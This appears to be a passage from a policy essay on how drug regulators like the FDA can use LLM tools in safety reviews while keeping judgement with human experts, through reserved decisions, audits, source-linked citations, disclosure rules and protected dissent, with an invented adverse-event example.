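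Mondaq's *FDA Warning Letter To Empower Pharmacy* notes that the letter states the FDA's position and that no court has ruled on it. Empower told CBS News that it had already fixed many of the problems.

The FDA has not applied this reasoning to its own staff, and the comparison with AI-drafted reviews is the author's. A prescriber who clicks on a ready-made statement and a reviewer who signs a ready-made conclusion both put their names to a judgement they didn't write. Either may have thought hard about it first, but the document doesn't show whether they did. An outsider could therefore look for the same three kinds of evidence in a drug review.

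The equivalent of a missing determination would be a review that reports the LLM's findings but doesn't give the reviewer's reasons for her conclusion about this drug. This is probably the most useful of the three, because a reader can look for those reasons in the document. Including them still wouldn't prove that she had checked the evidence (section 4).

Repeated wording is weaker evidence of an unexamined decision in a drug review than in a prescription. The law requires the prescriber to answer questions about an individual patient, so a hundred identical answers are suspicious. Regulators have good reasons to use standard phrases, which make reviews easier to compare and help the agency treat companies alike. An LLM can also word the same unexamined conclusion differently each time, so varied wording would not be reassuring either.

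At five hours per summary, a reviewer who signs ten in a 40-hour week cannot have checked every claim, whatever she wrote in her reviews. She might have had a good reason to check some less closely, for example if regulators have known the drug's ingredient for decades. But the FDA did not accept the prescribers' signatures as sufficient evidence of individual judgement, and a company or a patient could reasonably ask the agency for more than a signature too.

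## Which institutional designs keep judgement with experts?

An agency that wants its experts to exercise judgement, and not just sign, has to change the steps before sign-off. Nobody seems to have compared regulatory reviews with and without the safeguards below. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals and from the agencies that advise health systems on which treatments to pay for.

### Limits on what the tool may do

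An agency can keep a written list of judgements that staff may not leave to an AI tool. The list guards against drift, as when an office buys software to find safety reports and later uses it to judge them. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* (Baser, 2026), a review of policy on AI in health economics, describes rules of this kind in US health insurance. In 2024 the federal Medicare agency told private insurers that they could not deny a patient's admission on the basis of AI alone, and California requires a licensed physician to review decisions about whether care is medically necessary. Baser adds that only voluntary statements govern the use of AI to produce the evidence that determines whether insurers cover a treatment.

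A list of reserved decisions is easy to write, and the FDA's AI councils could maintain one. But it is easy to evade if it names only final decisions. An insurer could satisfy the word "alone" by having a doctor agree with the software in seconds, and a drug agency's list that reserved only "approval" would not cover the liver summary in section 4. A more useful list would name the earlier judgements about which studies count, whether a drug caused an injury, how bad a harm is, and when a case deserves an exception. Staff could still use AI to gather arguments on these questions, but a named person would write the answer and the reasons.

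Agencies can also grade each use of AI by how much it influences a decision and how bad a mistake would be. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 proposes this for companies that use AI to support a drug application. It defines a model's risk as a combination of "model influence", meaning how much the model's output contributes compared with other evidence, and "decision consequence". Companies would have to show that the model is credible, with more evidence for riskier uses. The guidance was still a draft in September 2026, and it excludes AI that companies use only to work more efficiently.

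In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mintz, the paper considers these devices along two axes. One is the consequences of relying on a wrong output. The other is how much the device does and how independently, from offering information to taking clinical action on its own.

The FDA could apply either scheme to Elsa, but the grades would differ. Suppose one reviewer reads a safety summary alongside the trial reports and another reads it instead of them. The summary influences the second reviewer more, so that use would get a higher grade under the drug guidance. The device paper's scheme would probably grade both uses the same, because the tool does the same thing in each. That scheme is easier to apply in advance, but it misses the main danger, which is that a reviewer reads only the summary. An agency could combine the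 two schemes by assuming that reviewers read only the summary until it has records that they also read the reports. Without that assumption, it could lower any grade by promising that a person will check. The drug industry's US trade association has asked the FDA how a human in the loop should affect the grade, which the draft guidance does not explain.

Baser proposes measuring AI's influence on a recommendation through "decision reversal analysis". The analyst replaces the AI component with the older method, or with a plausible worst case, and reports whether the recommendation changes. In one study he cites, software estimated how long cancer patients lived before their disease got worse. The median was 30 months when it used radiology reports and 23 months when it used doctors' notes, a difference that could change whether a drug looks worth its price. Baser knows of no reporting standard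 that requires this analysis. Repeating every review would cancel out the time saved, so an agency might run the analysis on one review in twenty and on any close decision.

### Protecting the reviewer's own view

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may adjust it too little (section 9). To prevent this, she could read the main evidence and enter a provisional judgement before the software shows her any AI output. The software would lock that entry, and she would have to record her reasons if she later changed her mind. South Africa's assessors did something similar, although only to test LEXI (section 3).

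There is good evidence that wrong AI suggestions mislead experts, but much less that recording a view first prevents this. Baser cites an experiment in which experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46% when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In another, with 457 clinicians, explanations of the AI's output did not significantly protect them from a biased model. Neither result shows that recording a view first would have helped. Doing so could even cause harm when the tool is right. In a trial with 50 physicians that Baser also cites, an LLM working alone scored 16 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians without access to it. Physicians who could consult it scored only 2 points higher than those who could not, a difference that may be due to chance. A reviewer who has already recorded her view may be even slower to accept good advice. The locked entries would at least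 let the agency find out whether its staff more often reject good advice or accept bad advice.

The main drawback is that reviewers spend the reading time the agency hoped to save, so the agency might require a prior view only for judgements on the reserved list. Reviewers could evade the rule by writing something vague, such as "no major concerns so far". A form that requires a definite answer ("probable", "possible" or "unlikely") and the evidence behind it would make this harder.

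Linking each claim to its source addresses a different failure, in which the tool invents or misquotes evidence. In RAPS's *FDA says Elsa can't hallucinate*, Jeremy Walsh, then the agency's chief AI officer, said that if Elsa had to cite documents from a library, "it can't hallucinate", but conceded that it could when staff used it without one. His claim is too strong even when Elsa uses a library. Readers can catch an invented document by following the link, but LLMs also cite the wrong passage of a real one (section 6) or draw a stronger conclusion than the passage supports (section 5).

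Suzuki built a stricter version. His software looks up each quotation in the source, so invented ones fail automatically. It also records the model, hardware and settings so that someone else can reproduce the output. He produced 776 assessments of medical devices and repeated the process with interruptions, on another machine and on a later day, and every result was identical. Making the model's answers repeatable lengthened one heavy run by 18%, which seems a modest slowdown. An independent test would be useful, since his company built the system.

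A genuine quotation can still be the wrong one to rely on, and reviewers can't find a trial the tool missed by following its links. The output should therefore also list the studies that the tool did not use (section 4). Reviewers can bypass these checks by not opening the links. An agency can log which links they open, but that doesn't prove they read the page.

### Looking for what the tool missed

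When staff read only the cases a tool ranks highly, serious cases that it ranks too low can stay hidden for years. An agency can look for them by having people read a random sample of the low-ranked cases. In section 5's example, 20 of 1,000 reports were serious, and staff who read the 50 highest-scoring reports found 14 of them. If someone reads 100 of the remaining 950 at random, there is a 51% chance of finding none of the other six. If the agency repeats this audit for ten such batches of 1,000 reports, the chance of finding none falls to about 0.1%. At ten minutes per report, each audit of 100 reports takes about 17 hours.

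An audit like this estimates how often the tool fails, but it helps few of the affected patients because, on average, more than five of the six serious reports stay unread. If the estimated failure rate is too high, staff have to lower the threshold or read the remaining reports. The same applies to audits of factories that the FDA's AI marks as low risk. An auditor who knows that the tool gave a case a low score may expect to find nothing, so the agency should mix low-scoring cases with high-scoring ones and hide the scores.

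Agencies can audit their staff too. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, suggests checking how often officials override AI recommendations, and whether they approve them faster than they could have read them. Override rates are hard to interpret (section 4), and officials who know that someone is counting may override the tool at random. A more informative test would be to give reviewers closed cases with deliberate errors in the AI's draft and count how many of the errors they catch.

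An agency can first test the tool on its own data, because developers' results do not always hold up elsewhere. Baser cites a commercial model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The vendor reported a 0.76 to 0.83 chance that the model would score a random patient with sepsis above one without it, where guessing would give 0.5. An outside test on 38,455 hospital stays found 0.63.

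The FDA's automated system for such tests (section 2) is called REN Bench, according to Skadden. The agency has not published which tasks the system covers, how the models scored, or what score they need to pass. It has disclosed more about a benchmark for questions about drug labels, which researchers built with its Office of Generic Drugs and presented in a public FDA webcast, *Large Language Models for Interrogating Drug Labels* (2026). Other agencies have not set clear pass marks either. *Use of artificial intelligence and machine learning (AI/ML) in health technology assessment*, a review of guidance from the bodies that assess treatments for health systems, found no minimum standards for particular tasks.

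Pass marks need to be specific because an average can hide a serious weakness. Baser cites software that extracted the stage of patients' cancers from their records. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.89 for the size and local extent of the tumour but only 0.24 for whether the cancer had spread to distant organs. An agency also has to repeat its tests when it changes supplier, even if the model stays the same. Suzuki sent identical requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 through two cloud services. The passages it cited varied between runs on 11 of 70 prompts through one service, but on only one prompt through the other.

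The FDA's device paper describes a fuller model of validation. Mintz reports that the agency is considering tests of competence like those for human clinicians, covering knowledge, safety and communication, followed by a trial under realistic conditions. Once a device was on sale, its maker would repeat the tests periodically and have clinicians review samples of its output. The FDA could apply the same checks to Elsa. This would mostly require time from experts, who have to write the correct answers and may disagree on them (section 6). The results can also mislead an agency if it takes the answers from old reviews that staff wrote with the tool's help.

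### Disclosure and dissent

If a published review stated how staff had used AI, outsiders would know where to look for mistakes, but experience with companies suggests that asking for disclosure is not enough. *AI/ML in HTA Evidence Synthesis*, presented by Gautam, Anwar and colleagues in May 2026, screened 1,391 documents from three years of companies' submissions to health-technology assessors, the bodies that assess treatments for health systems. Of these, 468 came from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), 264 from Canada and 659 from Germany. Only three documents, all from NICE, reported using AI or machine learning in a literature review (0.2% of the total and 0.6% of NICE's documents). The count does not show how many companies used AI without reporting it, or how the assessors used AI themselves.

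Yap, Awasthi and colleagues, in *Infrequent and Limited to Literature Reviews*, found AI use in 5 of 142 cancer submissions to NICE (3.5%). Companies usually named the tool but said little about what it did. The team first searched the papers with a ChatGPT-5 workflow, which flagged 49 submissions, and people then rejected 44. An earlier count, *The landscape of the use of artificial intelligence and machine learning*, found 14 cases in 6,097 records from four countries between 2016 and 2024.

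Baser contrasts such figures with surveys in which 25% to 81% of respondents reported using AI. Those surveys covered other groups, including academics and doctors, so the gap does not measure how much companies conceal. He suspects that companies often misunderstand the duty to disclose, thinking it applies when AI wrote the text but not when it chose the studies. He proposes that they name each function AI performed, such as selecting evidence or deciding which patients count, and report what share of the output human reviewers checked and how often the reviewers disagreed with it.

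European guidance requires companies to identify "any outputs or judgments that are either AI-generated or AI-informed" in their dossiers for joint European assessments, according to Becaris Publishing's *HTA Coordination Group issues guidance*. They must also name the tool and its version and keep their prompts in case an assessor asks for them. Using AI to correct spelling and grammar is exempt. A regulator could comply with such a rule more easily than a company, because its own logs could supply most of the required information. It could also evade the rule by putting a generic statement, such as "AI assisted in the preparation of this review", in every document.

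Protected dissent addresses cases where someone at the agency sees a problem and the agency ignores it, which better software can't fix. A reviewer who disagrees writes down her reasons, which stay in the file, and her managers may not punish her for it. Dissent did not stop the approval of aducanumab (section 7), but it let outsiders see which objections the agency had overruled.

Job protection for reviewers who dissent may be weakening in the United States. Caputo notes that a rule of February 2026 created a class of federal jobs whose holders can be dismissed without the usual procedures and appeals. If an agency moved its senior reviewers into that class, dissent would become much riskier for them. AI could also make dissent rarer even if no one punishes it, because colleagues who have all read the same AI summary have less reason to disagree. This is another reason to have reviewers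 record a view before they read the summary.

Advisory committees bring in experts whose careers don't depend on the agency, but they are slow and expensive. The agency also decides when to call one and what to ask, so the advisers on the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab never voted on the surrogate endpoint that justified its approval. If AI drafts the committee's briefing papers as well as the reviewer's material, the advisers and the reviewer may both miss a trial that it omits. Advisers would be a better check if they received a list of every study in the dossier, could ask for any of them, and could add their own questions.

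### The "Fourth Settlement": AI as an aid to oversight

Most of these designs protect experts from AI, but Caputo would also use AI to help outsiders check the experts. He argues that modern government needs specialists, but that courts, legislators and the public cannot easily follow their reasoning. US law therefore requires records and procedures, which have themselves become a burden. In his example, the Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change one number in an air-quality standard and had to process 700,000 comments.

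Caputo thinks AI could make such decisions easier to understand. A legislator's assistant might ask which assumptions a cost estimate depends on, and how different assumptions would change the conclusion. A patient group with access to the file could ask which trials a drug's safety review had relied on. The human expert would still make the judgement, but more people could question it.

Caputo also proposes three changes to the law. First, an agency would add a "Model and System Dossier" to its record of a decision. The dossier would document the AI's purpose, test results, known weaknesses and changes over time, who is responsible for it, and whether the people overseeing it ever use their discretion. Second, the agency would have to give notice when an update materially changed the results, the reasons behind them or the people they affect. Third, courts would presume that the technical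 parts of a decision were reasonable if the agency had passed a proper independent audit. He calls this "deference to audit", in contrast to deference to an agency's expertise.

Caputo considers the objection that his proposal adds yet more procedure. He replies that agencies can reuse one audit for thousands of decisions, so oversight should become cheaper relative to the work it covers. He accepts that the proposal fails if audit costs rise in step with the complexity of the systems. He also worries that an agency could slant the AI that explains its decisions, and suggests that an independent body check samples of the explanations.

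Deferring to audits creates another problem in scientific work. Suppose a summary tool passes its audit after capturing 98% of the important facts in tests, but then omits the trial with the liver injuries. A court would start by presuming the technical work was sound, and a challenger would have to identify the specific flaw. Caputo allows such challenges, but an injured patient rarely has the documents to make one. Auditors also need correct answers to score against, so they can certify a tool that extracts numbers much more convincingly than one that weighs conflicting studies. The duty to give notice of changes has a practical gap too. Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers changed between days under the same version name (section 5), so an agency would have to keep rerunning a fixed set of test questions to know that anything had changed.

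### Letting AI decide routine cases

A more radical proposal is to let AI make the easy decisions, so that experts have more time for the hard ones. Part of the argument comes from Caputo, who thinks AI could help most where officials apply fairly definite criteria to large numbers of cases, as with many permits and benefit claims. Officials make mistakes in such cases and treat similar people differently. A correction to a shared system improves every later decision, not just those of one official. Australia already lets computers make some decisions about medicines (section 4).

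Suppose officials decide 300 of 10,000 routine applications wrongly and an AI system would get only 200 wrong. The officials' mistakes would probably be scattered, but the system's might all concern the same ingredient, in which case one group of companies or patients would suffer most of the harm. That pattern would also make the fault easier to find and fix if someone were looking for it.

A more serious difficulty is deciding which cases are routine. LLMs disagree widely about which rules require judgement (section 6), and an application can look ordinary because the tool missed the unusual part, as LEXI sometimes did (section 3). Complaints would mostly reveal wrongful refusals, not wrongful approvals (section 4).

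The proposal is therefore most attractive where a fixed rule settles the case, mistakes come to light quickly and the agency can reverse them. Listing a vitamin that contains only permitted ingredients nearly meets these conditions. But in such cases, ordinary rule-based software can often do the job and is easier to check than an LLM. Caputo doesn't extend the argument to drug approvals, where he thinks AI should make expert judgement easier to audit. For choices such as how to balance drug safety against patients' access, he wants AI to clarify the choice and leave the decision to people.

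### One adverse-event review, from first report to signed memo

The FDA already uses AI in this work. Elsa summarises adverse events (section 2), and *ThinkTrends' Agentic AI Goes Live At FDA* (Deswal, 2026) reported in April that an outside company's AI agents were processing adverse-event reports there at scale. The table shows how an agency could combine the designs above for the invented arthritis drug in section 5, which had 600 reports from 40,000 patients, including four liver injuries.

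| Stage | What AI does | What people do | What the file records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Copies the patient, drug, dates and event into fields; suggests duplicates | A safety officer checks the fields against the report | The original report, the AI's version and settings, and any corrections |
| Triage | Scores each report for seriousness | Staff read every report of a death, hospital stay or possible liver injury, all other high scorers, and a random tenth of the rest | The scores, the threshold and who chose it, and the audit's findings |
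| Finding the cases | Searches for reports that fit a definition | The reviewer writes the definition; a colleague repeats the search another way | The definition, both searches, and the borderline reports left out |
| First view | Nothing | The reviewer reads the four original reports and judges the cause of each injury | Her locked judgement and reasons |
| Comparison | Drafts a summary with linked quotations | The reviewer opens the links and keeps or changes her view | Each change and the reason for it |
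| Second view | Nothing | Another doctor judges the four cases without seeing the draft or the first reviewer's answers | Both doctors' judgements, including any disagreement |
| Recommendation | Formats the memo and tests the links | The reviewer recommends a warning, a further study or no action | Her reasons, any dissent, and each function AI performed |
| Decision | Nothing | The division director reads the memo, any dissent and the four reports | The director's own reasons and signature |

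A little evidence supports splitting the work into steps like these. *Thunk.AI Publishes Open Benchmark for AI Automation in Pharmacovigilance Case Intake*, a vendor's press release, describes a test of similar work that drug companies do when reports arrive. Three models that handled the whole procedure in a single step each missed 3 to 9 of the 37 reports that needed urgent filing. They missed none within the vendor's structured workflow, but Thunk.AI designed the test and sells the workflow.

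Suppose a doctor describes one of the liver injuries as "yellow eyes and exhaustion", and the AI codes it as fatigue and gives it a low score. The report still reaches a person because it mentions that the patient went to hospital. If the doctor had forgotten to mention the hospital, the random audit would have only a 10% chance of picking up the report, though the colleague's second search might find it by looking for yellow eyes or skin. Even if everyone missed it, the agency would still have three cases when it expected 0.4, and chance alone would produce at least three cases less than 1% of the time.

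At the comparison stage, the AI's draft calls the injuries "rare" and leaves out that one patient fell ill again after restarting the drug. The reviewer notices the omission because she had already given this second illness as her main reason for judging the drug the probable cause. The second doctor rates the drug as only a possible cause in another case, since that patient drank heavily, and the file keeps both opinions.

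If the rules and scores send 80 of the 600 reports to staff, and the audit adds 52 of the other 520, people read 132 reports. At ten minutes each, this takes 22 hours, compared with 100 hours for all 600. The doctors would need to work on the four liver cases with or without AI.

The director may still decide against a warning, for instance because the drug helps patients who have no other treatment. But the director then has to explain in the memo why ten times the expected number of liver injuries is acceptable, and anyone who disagrees can base their objection on the reviewer's reasons.
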